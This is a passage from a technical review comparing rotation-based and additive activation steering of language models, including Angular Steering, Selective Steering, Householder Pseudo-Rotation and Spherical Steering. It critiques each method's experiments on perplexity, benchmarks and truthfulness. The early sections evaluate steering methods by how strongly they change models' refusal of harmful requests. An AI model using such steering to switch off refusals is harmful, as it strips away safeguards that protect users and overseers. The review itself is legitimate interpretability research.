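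Another version of the test kept the concept direction but replaced the second axis, which came from principal component analysis, with a random one. Steering became weaker and less smooth in most models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still responded well, and in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the effect remained clear but shifted to a different part of the circle.

### A fixed plane or the activation's own plane?

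Vu and Nguyen also compared their fixed plane with the plane that contains the activation and the concept direction. They rotated activations in both cases, so this is a comparison of planes and does not show whether rotation is better than addition. The table gives the output perplexity over all the angles they tested:

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane, mean | Fixed plane, maximum | Activation's own plane, mean | Activation's own plane, maximum |
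|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.0 | 8.8 | 17.2 | 3.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.9 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 35.1 |

In every model, the maximum is far lower with the fixed plane. Vu and Nguyen conclude that the fixed plane isolates the concept better, while the activation's own plane disturbs unrelated features.

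A simpler explanation is that the same angle produces a much larger edit in the activation's own plane, because the whole activation lies in that plane. There, a target of 0 degrees replaces the example activation of length 13 with 13 times the concept direction. This erases the part of length 12 that the fixed plane would have preserved and makes all activations of equal length identical, so gibberish is the natural result. At 90 degrees, the same rotation amounts to ablation with norm restoration, which is a small edit for a token with a low concept score. Benchmark scores fit this explanation, since they fell sharply at most angles but were close to normal near 90 degrees. A comparison at equal concept scores would show whether the fixed plane has any advantage beyond making smaller edits.

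The means are harder to interpret. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the mean is 3.7 in the activation's own plane and 8.8 in the fixed plane, both far below the unsteered 15.0. Repetitive text could explain low values, and so could the change in behaviour, because Vu and Nguyen found that the unsteered models predicted refusals less well than direct answers. Gemma's steadiness in the fixed plane may reflect how little the rotation affected that model.

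In a separate experiment, Vu and Nguyen tuned both rotation and addition, then measured refusal with HarmBench, a classifier of harmful responses. The two methods had identical scores in all six models. But the experiment applied both in the activation's own plane, where their results differ only in length as long as addition can produce the same turn, so one would expect a tie. None of these experiments compares rotation in the fixed plane with ordinary addition.

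### Choosing layers by opposite signs

Dang and Ngo's method, Selective Steering, makes two changes to Angular Steering. It rotates by an angle, and it acts only at layers where the two groups' mean activations have components of opposite sign along the concept direction:

$$(\mu_+ \cdot b_1)(\mu_- \cdot b_1) < 0$$

If cheerful texts averaged 2 and gloomy ones −1 at some layer, the method would steer there. If they averaged 5 and 2, it would skip the layer, even though the gap is the same. The rule thus depends on where zero lies as well as on how well the layer separates the groups. In the models Dang and Ngo studied, the separation was small in early layers and larger in later ones.

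The position of zero plausibly matters because a half-turn reverses the sign of the component along the concept direction. Averages of 2 and −1 become −2 and 1, which are close to values the layer normally holds, but averages of 5 and 2 become −5 and −2, which may be unlike any input the later weights have received.

Dang and Ngo tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They chose the angle at which each method affected refusal most and then measured general abilities at that angle. These are the accuracies on the shortened arithmetic test:

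| Model | Unsteered | Angular Steering | Adaptive | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43% | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 46% | 81% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 64% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% | 0% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 0% | 8% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 0% | 93% | 93% |

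Selective Steering preserved this ability in all eight models, while the plain version of Angular Steering destroyed it in four. The adaptive version also rotates to an angle, but it stayed within eight points of the unsteered score in seven models. The rotation formula alone is therefore probably not enough to ruin a model.

Selective Steering's advantage is clearer in averages over the whole circle. On Gemma-2-9B, the share of repeated four-token sequences was 99% with plain Angular Steering, 51% with the adaptive version and 15% with Selective Steering. On Qwen2.5-3B, 76% of the characters were Latin letters or common symbols with the plain version and nearly 100% with Selective Steering, which is consistent with Vu and Nguyen's observation of Chinese text from the same model. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, repetition was about 10% with both the plain and selective versions.

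The results for Gemma-2-9B conflict with those of Vu and Nguyen, who reported that their models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent around the whole circle even without the adaptive rule. A difference in implementation might explain the conflict. Gemma 2 also normalizes module outputs, so code that rotated at every normalization layer would rotate these outputs before they are added to the residual stream.

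### Do the ablations separate the two changes?

Dang and Ngo tried to measure the contribution of each change on three models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B). To test the choice of layers, they rotated by the same angle at the selected layers, all layers, the first half, the second half or a random half. Rotating at the selected layers affected refusal most, followed by rotating at all layers. The other choices had much smaller effects, often close to zero. But they had picked the angle that worked best for the selected layers, which gave that choice an advantage.

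To test the formula, they kept the selected layers and compared rotation by an angle with rotation to an angle. Rotation by an angle had a strong effect and rotation to an angle had almost none, which they took as evidence that preserving length is essential. The experiment can't show that, because both formulas preserve length. It also used the same number in both formulas, although the number is an offset in the first and a destination in the second. For example, rotating $(3, 4)$ by 180 degrees gives $(-3, -4)$, while rotating it to 180 degrees gives $(-5, 0)$. They had tuned the number for rotation by an angle, so the result shows that this setting doesn't work well for rotation to an angle, but not how well rotation to an angle would work at its own best setting.

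Both ablations measure refusal but not coherence, so they can't establish which change prevents gibberish. With rotation by an angle at all layers, PolyGuard, a moderation classifier, flagged far more outputs than the other judges did. Dang and Ngo read those outputs and found that PolyGuard had been triggered by incoherent and repetitive text. This indirect evidence suggests that changing the formula is not enough to keep the text coherent and that the choice of layers matters more. A direct test would tune both formulas separately on the selected layers and on all layers, then measure coherence in all four cases.

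### Why addition and rotation have identical scores

In Dang and Ngo's main comparison, addition and plain Angular Steering have identical scores from HarmBench and the three other judges of refusal in all eight models. Two different edits would be unlikely to match this often by chance.

The scores for addition probably come from the rotation experiment, restricted to half the circle. The documentation that Dang and Ngo published with their code describes the addition mode as a special case of standard rotation and lists a script that finds the best angle for addition. Another script has an option to limit angles to 180 degrees. The two methods' scores would match whenever a best angle for rotation lay in that half. Their benchmark results differ in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, perhaps because two angles had equal refusal scores and the scripts picked different ones.

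Rotation can replace addition in the activation's own plane, apart from the change in length, but not in a fixed plane. Adding a multiple of the concept direction to the example activation changes only the 3, and rescaling afterwards keeps the ratio of the 4 to the 12 at 1 to 3. Rotation to 0 degrees in the fixed plane changes the 4 to 0 and keeps the 12, which addition cannot do with any coefficient. If the scores did come from fixed-plane rotation, the table contains no test of addition, and addition's apparent collapse on both Gemma models is rotation's collapse reported a second time.

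### Tests by other researchers

Nguyen and colleagues tested Angular Steering on Gemma-2-9B-it and found that it preserved benchmark performance but had little effect on the target behaviour. This fits the weak effect that Vu and Nguyen saw in that model. Addition had a larger effect but reduced performance by 10% to 20%.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, is a test case beyond refusal and emotion. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on three models and three datasets in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*. At the most favourable settings, Angular Steering increased sycophantic answers by 13.2% on average but reduced them by only 2.0%. Addition increased them by 11.4% and reduced them by 13.2%.

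Chen and colleagues also measured whether behaviour changed steadily as the steering strength rose. For Angular Steering, the rank correlation between setting and behaviour was −0.29, where 1 would be a perfectly steady increase. This number is hard to interpret because the method's settings form a circle. A concept score that follows $\cos\theta$ falls and then rises again, so even perfect control would give a correlation near zero over a full turn. They also found that changing the angle made little difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and that opposite angles led to similar behaviour in Gemma-2-9B-it. These two findings are more damaging, because the circular settings don't explain them.

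## How does steering along the shortest arc work?

Rotating an activation in a fixed plane limits how close it can get to the concept direction. Spherical Steering removes this limit by rotating the activation in the plane that contains both vectors. The activation then follows the great-circle arc, the shortest path on the sphere, and can stop at any point up to and including the concept direction. An earlier method, Householder Pseudo-Rotation, moves activations along the same kind of arc but has to learn how far to turn them.

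### Householder Pseudo-Rotation

In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) observed that activations in the same layer of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models have similar lengths. They wanted to rotate the activations for false answers toward those for true answers without changing these lengths. Computing a separate rotation matrix for every activation would be slow, so they looked for a faster way to get the same effect.

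Their method first trains a linear probe to separate the activations of correct and incorrect answers. The probe has no bias term, so its boundary is a hyperplane through the origin. If an activation $h$ falls on the incorrect side, the method reflects it across this hyperplane:

$$h_{\text{ref}} = h - 2(w \cdot h)\,w$$

Here $w$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, pointing to the correct side. This reflection is the Householder transformation. A small neural network then predicts an angle between 0 and 180 degrees, and the method rotates the original activation by that angle in the plane of $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$. The network learns to predict the angle between activations at the same position in a correct and an incorrect answer. For activations from correct answers, it learns to predict zero.

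The difference between $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is a multiple of $w$, so the plane they span also contains $w$. The method therefore moves the activation along the great-circle arc toward $w$ and uses the reflection only to find the plane.

Pham and Nguyen edited the five layers where the probe was most accurate and tested on the half of TruthfulQA that they had held out. They compared their method with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a 2023 method that adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. The table gives the share of questions on which the model preferred the correct answer:

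| Model | Unedited | ITI | Reflection only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 29.6% | 33.7% | 30.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 36.4% | 39.9% | 35.9% | 52.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.3% | not tested | 53.8% | 55.0% |

The gains are large for both Llama models. For Mistral, the gain is well within the standard error of about 2.5 points.

Reflection alone had almost no effect, and Pham and Nguyen conclude that the predicted angle is essential. But reflection may have failed because it turns activations too little. An activation with a cosine of −0.1 to $w$ turns by only 11.5 degrees when reflected. Turning every activation by the same larger angle would show whether predicting the angle matters or only the size of the turn.

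They also trained a network to predict a separate vector to add to each activation. It scored 33.7% on Llama 2 and 29.3% on Llama 3, where it did worse than no edit. So adapting the edit to each activation is not enough by itself, although a whole vector is much harder to predict than one angle.

Householder Pseudo-Rotation seemed to preserve fluency. On Wikipedia text, Llama 2's perplexity was 13.71 without editing, 13.72 with Householder Pseudo-Rotation and 14.20 with ITI at its recommended strength. At a little over three times that strength, ITI raised Llama 2's perplexity to 133.7 and Llama 3's to 4,303. But Householder Pseudo-Rotation changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, which suggests that it hardly edited the activations on these passages. The probe and the angle network can each leave an activation unchanged, so the constant radius may explain little of the result.

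Vu and Nguyen cite the method as a forerunner of Angular Steering. You et al. kept the method's arcs but dropped its trained probe and angle network.

### Moving part of the way along the arc

Spherical Steering (You et al.) came out in February 2026 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML that year. Its concept direction $d$ is the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers, taken at the last token of each question followed by an answer.

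Let $\theta$ be the angle between an activation $h$ and $d$, so that $\cos\theta$ is the concept score, and let $r$ be the activation's radius. The method moves the activation a fraction $t$ of the way along the arc by spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, a formula that Shoemake introduced to computer animation in 1985:

$$h' = r\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\frac{h}{r} + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,d\right)$$

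The two sine weights give the sum in the brackets a length of 1, and multiplying by $r$ restores the original radius. The remaining angle is $(1-t)\theta$, so the new concept score is $\cos((1-t)\theta)$.

Take the activation from earlier examples, with a radius of 100 and a concept score of 0.1. It starts 84.3 degrees from $d$. Halfway along the arc, both weights are 0.674, and the new activation is

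$$h' = 0.674\,h + 67.4\,d = 0.674\,(h + 100\,d)$$

The activation is now 42.1 degrees from $d$, with a concept score of 0.74 and a radius of 100. The expression in the last brackets is ordinary additive steering with a coefficient of 100. Adding a vector along $d$ that is as long as the activation gives the same direction as rotating halfway along the arc, because the sum of two vectors of equal length bisects the angle between them.

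For every other fraction short of the whole arc, there is also a coefficient that gives the same direction:

$$\alpha = r\,\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin((1-t)\theta)}$$

| Fraction of the arc | Angle to $d$ | Concept score | Length left across $d$ | Equivalent coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.3° | 0.10 | 99.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 63.2° | 0.45 | 89 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 42.1° | 0.74 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 21.1° | 0.93 | 36 | 248 |
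| 0.9 | 8.4° | 0.99 | 15 | 662 |
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0 | none |

Adding a vector and then rescaling moves an activation along the same arc as slerp, but at an uneven speed. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) proves this in the context of image search. Slerp is more convenient because equal steps turn a given activation by equal angles.

The scale also makes it easy to request very strong edits. At $t = 0.9$, only 15 of the original 99.5 units perpendicular to $d$ remain. At $t = 1$, the activation becomes $100\,d$, whatever its original direction. The next module then receives the same input for every token fully rotated at that layer, and the model can recover the context only through attention to unedited tokens.

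Steering by a fixed fraction of the arc rotates activations by different amounts, because they start at different angles from the target direction. Steering halfway takes one activation from 120 degrees to 60 and another from 60 degrees to 30. The activation that started further from the target turns more but stays further away.

### The alignment gate

Spherical Steering normally uses a gate to compute the fraction $t$ for each token from its activation's concept score $c$, so that activations already pointing toward $d$ stay unchanged.

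The gate borrows the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions. Its density around a central direction $m$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa\, m \cdot u}$, where $u$ is the unit vector in question and $\kappa$ sets how tightly the distribution clusters. You and colleagues score the activation under two such distributions, one centred on $d$ and one on $-d$, and convert the scores to probabilities. Subtracting the probability for $d$ from the probability for $-d$ gives

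$$\delta = \frac{e^{-\kappa c} - e^{\kappa c}}{e^{-\kappa c} + e^{\kappa c}} = -\tanh(\kappa c)$$

This number is close to 1 for activations that point away from the concept and close to −1 for those that point toward it. The user sets a threshold $\beta$ and a strength $s$ between 0 and 1. If $\delta$ is at or below the threshold, $t$ is zero. Otherwise

$$t = s\,\frac{\delta - \beta}{1 - \beta}$$

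With $\kappa = 20$, the value that You and colleagues suggest, the gate is very steep. This is what it does at a threshold of 0.3 and a strength of 0.8:

| Concept score before | Fraction of the arc | Concept score after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| −0.05 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| −0.10 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

An activation 91 degrees from the concept direction hardly moves, while one at 96 degrees rotates about three quarters of the way there. The gate also reverses the order of activations, so one that leaned slightly away from truthfulness ends up much closer to the truthful direction than one that leaned slightly toward it. The activation in the worked example above, which has a score of 0.1, would not move at all.

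You et al. show that $\delta$ always falls as the concept score rises, so the gate based on the von Mises–Fisher distribution amounts to just a cut-off on the score followed by a ramp. Changing $\kappa$ only shifts the cut-off and changes the steepness of the ramp.

### Results on truthfulness and other tasks

You et al. tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, using two-fold cross-validation so that they never tested on the questions used to build the direction. Besides ITI, the baselines were Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds a difference in means to the residual stream, and SADI-HEAD, which rescales individual coordinates in selected attention heads. They tuned each method separately. A fourth baseline put five worked examples in the prompt, without steering.

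The multiple-choice score is the average of three scores based on the probabilities the model gives the listed answers. For written answers, two judge models rated truthfulness and informativeness, and the combined score is the product of the two percentages.

| Method | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, written answers | Qwen, multiple choice | Qwen, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 38.2 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 74.4 |
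| Five examples | 42.1 | 38.9 | 46.3 | 76.9 |
| ITI | 42.0 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 67.8 |
| CAA | 40.5 | 49.7 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| SADI-HEAD | 41.7 | 51.2 | 41.7 | 69.1 |
| Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 77.8 |

Spherical Steering has the highest score in every column, and its lead is much larger in multiple choice than in written answers. You et al. argue that additive methods improve one at the expense of the other. That is true of ITI on both Qwen and Llama and of CAA on Qwen, but CAA slightly improved Llama's written answers.

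Steering with the same kind of direction affected the two models differently. Llama's written answers improved only in informativeness, which rose from 58.6% to 66.6%, while truthfulness stayed at about 82%. With Qwen, truthfulness rose from 83.7% to 88.0% and informativeness barely changed.

They ran five other multiple-choice tests on Llama. In COPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, accuracy rose from 83% to 95%, while the best other method reached 84%. In StoryCloze, where it picks the more sensible ending to a four-sentence story, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.1%, compared with 79.0% for CAA. The gains on MMLU, WinoGrande and BoolQ were between one and three points.

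The COPA test had only 100 questions, so the lead over the next-best method is 11 questions. The StoryCloze result is much more reliable because it is based on 1,511 questions. Each benchmark had its own training questions, so these results don't show that a truthfulness direction helps with stories.

### What happens at full strength

In the most revealing experiment, You and colleagues increased the steering strength on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They rotated activations at layer 24 and fixed the threshold at −0.05, so the gate acted on nearly every activation that pointed away from the truthful direction. The multiple-choice column here counts only questions where a correct answer ranked first.

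| Strength | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2 |
| 0.4 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 96.5% | 47.1 |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3 |
| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% | 54.0 |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 93.6% | 25.3% | 23.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4 |

The combined score peaked at 54.3 and then fell to 11.4, less than a third of the unsteered score. The radius of every edited activation stayed the same throughout, so keeping the radius does not prevent collapse.

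These scores could have come from a model that wrote gibberish or from one that declined nearly every question. The prompt told the model to answer "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and TruthfulQA counts that reply as truthful but uninformative. Either way, the model's answers had become almost useless while its multiple-choice score was still rising.

Spreading the edit over several layers worked better than strengthening it at one. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the combined score for written answers was 52.2 with one edited layer, 73.9 with two, 74.4 with three, and about 70 with four or five. The improvement came from informativeness, which rose from 62.9% with one layer to 92.7% with three. These gains are several times larger than Spherical Steering's lead over CAA in the main comparison, so the choice of layers may matter more for written answers than the choice between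 rotating and adding.

### How much of the stability comes from the gate?

You et al. tested the gate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by comparing it, at a threshold of 0.3, with a version that applied the same strength to every token. Written answers deteriorated sharply at strengths above 0.6 without the gate, but their score remained stable even at 1.0 with it. Multiple-choice accuracy also stayed high over a wider range of strengths with the gate, peaking at a strength of 0.8, compared with 0.7 without it.

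Both versions keep the radius constant, so the difference at high strength comes from the gate, which leaves some tokens unchanged and rotates others only part of the way. Rotation without the gate still beat the additive baselines on multiple-choice questions at suitable strengths.

A gate did not prevent damage to the base Llama model in the strength sweep. Its threshold of −0.05 corresponds to a concept score of about 0.003, while the threshold of 0.3 used with Qwen corresponds to about −0.015. The two cut-offs are only one degree apart. Many activations may lie within that range, or the base model may tolerate strong edits less well than an instruction-tuned one. Testing both thresholds on the same model would distinguish between these explanations.

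### Equal loss of effective rank

If steering turns every token toward the same direction, the tokens' activations become more alike. You and colleagues measure this kind of collapse by effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of activations spreads over. One stacks the activations into a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_i$, which describe the spread along perpendicular directions. In its usual form, the effective rank is then

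$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one is nine times the other, the effective rank is 1.4, because most of the spread lies along one direction.

One experiment applied ten strengths of rotation and ten of CAA at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the drop in effective rank each time. When both methods had reduced effective rank by about 50, rotation scored 8 to 10 points higher in multiple choice. CAA's accuracy peaked early and then declined. Rotation also improved written answers over a wide range of rank losses, whereas CAA left them unchanged or made them worse.

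You and colleagues conclude that preserving length yields more benefit for the same amount of collapse. But if all tokens had the same radius and concept score, rotation and addition by equal angles would produce matrices that differ only by an overall factor, so their effective ranks would be identical. Any difference in the trade-off must come from how unevenly the two methods turn different tokens or from how the extra length affects later layers, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

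The gate setting is also uncertain. You et al. wanted to switch the gate off for this comparison and report a threshold of 0.999, but their formula blocks nearly all steering at that value. They may have meant −0.999, but even then the formula would steer an activation with a score of 0.1 at about 2% of full strength and one with a score of −0.1 at about 98%. Unless the code bypassed the formula, rotation still adapted to each token, while addition did not.

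### Is rotation responsible for the gains?

The main comparison has the same problem on a larger scale. Spherical Steering and CAA both edit the residual stream, but ITI and SADI-HEAD edit attention heads, so the location of the edit could explain differences from those two. ITI and CAA add a fixed vector to every token they edit, while Spherical Steering uses a separate angle for each token it edits and skips many others. Its users can also tune the strength and the threshold separately at each layer, which gives them more chances to find a good setting.

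None of these advantages requires rotation. Addition could use the same gate and set each token's coefficient with the formula above. The edited activation would then have the same direction as under Spherical Steering and differ only in length. Without that baseline, the results support the combination of rotation, gating and per-token strength but don't show how much rotation contributes.

Results from other researchers are mixed. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including Spherical Steering, on two Gemma 2 models. The models had to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions, and a judge model rated each answer for presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. In the comparison across languages on the 2-billion-parameter model, adding a difference in means raised the overall score by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0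 to 2, but Spherical Steering did not. The gains on TruthfulQA may not extend far, because bringing up an arbitrary concept is a different task from choosing a true answer, and You and colleagues had not tested Gemma.

One psychological theory arranges human values on a circle, with compatible values next to each other. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the shifts that steering causes reflect these relations. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the rank correlation with the theory was 0.40 for Spherical Steering and 0.46 for CAA, so rotation had no advantage in preserving the relations between values.

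In contrast, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports that a safety method with a length-preserving spherical update protected models from harmful prompts better than a matched additive version did. Matched comparisons like this one, which Aparin and Gaintseva also make, are more informative than comparisons of complete methods.

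## Does rotation work better than addition at large strengths?

When both edits turn an activation by the same angle, rotation does worse than addition at large strengths and about equally well at low strengths. Addition also lengthens the activation, which makes a strongly steered model more fluent, while rotation keeps the length fixed. This difference has limited practical importance because every version of the edit badly damages the model at the strengths where length matters most.

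### What a fair test needs

To isolate the effect of rotation, a comparison with addition must use the same concept direction, layer and angle for both methods. Researchers most often neglect the angle. If one method turns activations by 20 degrees and the other by 60, the second will usually change behaviour more and do more damage, regardless of what happens to the activations' length. Tuning each method for its own best result doesn't solve this, because the best settings can produce very different angles.

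Aparin and Gaintseva designed their steering experiments around these conditions. They used the seven models and four datasets from their probing study, with one difference-in-means direction for each pair of model and dataset. They applied every method to the residual stream at every token, three quarters of the way through the model (layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example).

They compared six methods. As before, $r$ is the radius of the activation $h$, $c$ is its concept score, $\theta$ is its angle to the concept direction $d$, and $v$ is the unit vector along the rest of the activation:

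| Method | Edited activation | Keeps the radius | Same final score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | $h + \alpha d$ | no | no |
| Restored addition | $h + \alpha d$, rescaled to length $r$ | yes | no |
| Matched addition | $h + \alpha d$, with a separate $\alpha$ for each token | no | yes |
| Strict rotation | $r(\gamma d + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v)$ | yes | yes |
| Fixed angular step | $r(\cos\theta' d + \sin\theta' v)$, with $\theta' = \max(\theta - \Delta, 0)$ | yes | no |
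| Scaled rotation | $\beta r(\gamma d + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v)$ | only if $\beta = 1$ | yes |

Aparin and Gaintseva call strict rotation "Spherical Steering", but it differs from the method that You and colleagues published under that name. Strict rotation has no gate, and it moves every token to the same target score instead of moving each one a fraction of the way along its arc. If a token starts above the target, strict rotation turns it back.

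The target scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which correspond to angles of 84, 73, 60 and 46 degrees from the concept direction. Matched addition, strict rotation and scaled rotation reach the target exactly at every token. The other three methods have a single strength setting, so Aparin and Gaintseva searched for the coefficient or angular step that brought the average score to the target. Scores for individual tokens still ended up well above or below the target.

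### Same angle, different radius

Strict rotation and matched addition give an activation the same direction but different lengths. The two methods had similar results on every measure at low target scores, but at high ones matched addition usually had much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy. Its effect on the intended behaviour was about the same as strict rotation's on average, though it varied between models and datasets.

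A little algebra shows that matched addition is itself a scaled rotation. Adding a multiple of $d$ doesn't change the part of the activation across $d$, which has length $r\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Scaled rotation gives that part a length of $\beta r\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. Both methods reach score $\gamma$, so they produce the same activation when these lengths are equal:

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}}$$

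For an activation that starts at right angles to the concept direction ($c = 0$), the radius factor $\beta$ is 1.005 at a target of 0.1, 1.05 at 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7. Matched addition and strict rotation are therefore almost the same edit at low targets and should perform about equally well there. At 0.7, matched addition makes the activation 40% longer than strict rotation does.

### Changing only the radius

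Aparin and Gaintseva then varied the radius factor directly. The table gives the mean perplexity ratio for each setting, with the mean change in task score in brackets, in percentage points:

| Target score | $\beta = 0.9$ | $\beta = 1.0$ | $\beta = 1.1$ | $\beta = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 (+2.0) | 1.10 (+1.6) | 1.11 (+1.2) | 1.12 (+0.8) |
| 0.3 | 1.76 (+6.5) | 1.71 (+6.0) | 1.69 (+6.2) | 1.69 (+6.0) |
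| 0.5 | 9.82 (+6.7) | 7.98 (+6.7) | 6.88 (+7.1) | 6.21 (+7.3) |
| 0.7 | 262.5 (+2.3) | 151.8 (+3.5) | 107.2 (+3.9) | 83.5 (+4.8) |

At a score of 0.7, lengthening the activation by 20% cut the perplexity ratio from 152 to 84, while the task score varied by less than 2.5 points across all four radii. The largest radius had the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs at this score and in 62 of 70 at 0.5. (Seven models, four datasets and two data splits would make only 56 runs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

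These ratios all indicate severe damage, and a model with a ratio of 84 or 152 would be useless for writing. If its normal perplexity is 10, a ratio of 84 makes it as uncertain as if it were choosing among 840 equally likely tokens, and a ratio of 152 raises that number to 1,520.

With the radius unchanged, going from 0.3 to 0.5 raised the task score by only 0.7 points but made the perplexity ratio almost five times as high. Going on to 0.7 lost about half of the task gain. On average, the best trade-off was therefore near 0.3, where changing the radius made almost no difference to perplexity, so the choice of radius hardly matters when the angle is sensible.

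At a score of 0.7, matched addition has a radius factor of 1.4, which is larger than any in the table. The improvement in the sweep shrinks with each step, and extending that trend to 1.4 gives a perplexity ratio of roughly 60. Matched addition would then be much better than strict rotation at this angle but still far too damaging to use.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest model, was the most sensitive. At a score of 0.7, its ratio was 453 with the original radius and 282 with a radius 20% longer. The ratio of 453 accounts for more than 40% of the overall average of 152, and the other six models average about 100. At a score of 0.5, its ratio fell from 19.2 to 11.2 with the longer radius, a bigger relative improvement than the average model's.

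Neither the perplexity test nor MMLU measures the quality of the text a steered model writes. The task scores don't reliably measure it either, because a classifier may count a string of cheerful words as positive even if it makes no sense.

### Fixed-strength methods

Plain and restored addition also give each activation the same direction and differ only in length. Their task scores and perplexity stayed close together at every target, including the high ones, so the length hardly mattered here.

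The next module receives the same input whether or not the length is restored. This counts against a common reason for restoring it, which *A Coin Flip Per Token* describes as preserving "the scale invariants assumed by downstream computations".

The fixed angular step did much worse than restored addition at high targets, with far higher perplexity, although both methods keep the radius. They differ in how they distribute the turn over tokens. The table shows what each does to four tokens, using a coefficient of 100 and a step of 42 degrees, which have the same effect on the first row:

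| Radius | Score before | Score after restored addition | Score after fixed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 100 | −0.30 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

Addition turns an activation less when it is long and more when it points away from the concept. The fixed step turns every activation by the same angle. The last row represents the unusually long first-token activation in a Llama or Qwen model, which addition turns by about one degree and the fixed step turns by 42 degrees.

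Preserving an activation's norm is not enough to keep a model stable. Dang and Ngo's rotation formula and the one in Angular Steering both preserve the norm, by Pythagoras's theorem. Dang and Ngo called norm preservation essential after comparing the two formulas, but they mistakenly believed that the one in Angular Steering changes the norm.

Strict rotation did, however, reach the highest task score of the five main methods (all except scaled rotation), with its target set to 0.5. Giving every token the same score seems to change behaviour effectively, even if it has serious drawbacks.

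### How fast should damage grow with strength?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues developed a theory of steering strength that helps explain why perplexity rises so steeply. They analysed a simplified language model that stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to score the possible next tokens. The model has no attention, MLPs or normalization, and they assumed it had learned its training data perfectly. They also treated a concept as a set of tokens, so cheerfulness would be a list of cheerful words.

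In this model, adding $\alpha$ times the unnormalized difference in means changes the probability of each next token $z$ as follows:

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

Here $M(z)$ is the token's log-odds, which measure how much more likely the token is after contexts that show the concept than after contexts that don't. Suppose the model can choose between three tokens, with log-odds of 3 for "ecstatic", 2 for "happy" and 0 for "table":

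| Strength $\alpha$ | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 1% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | 0% |

As the strength increases, "happy" first becomes more likely and then loses probability to "ecstatic". A token gains probability as long as its log-odds are above the current average, and that average rises with the strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token follows this pattern, and that tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. Only the tokens with the most extreme log-odds keep gaining or losing probability throughout. This suggests a useful middle range of strengths, where the model's output favours the concept but several words are still likely.

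The total probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve. The cost follows a different one. For small strengths, the rise in cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) is

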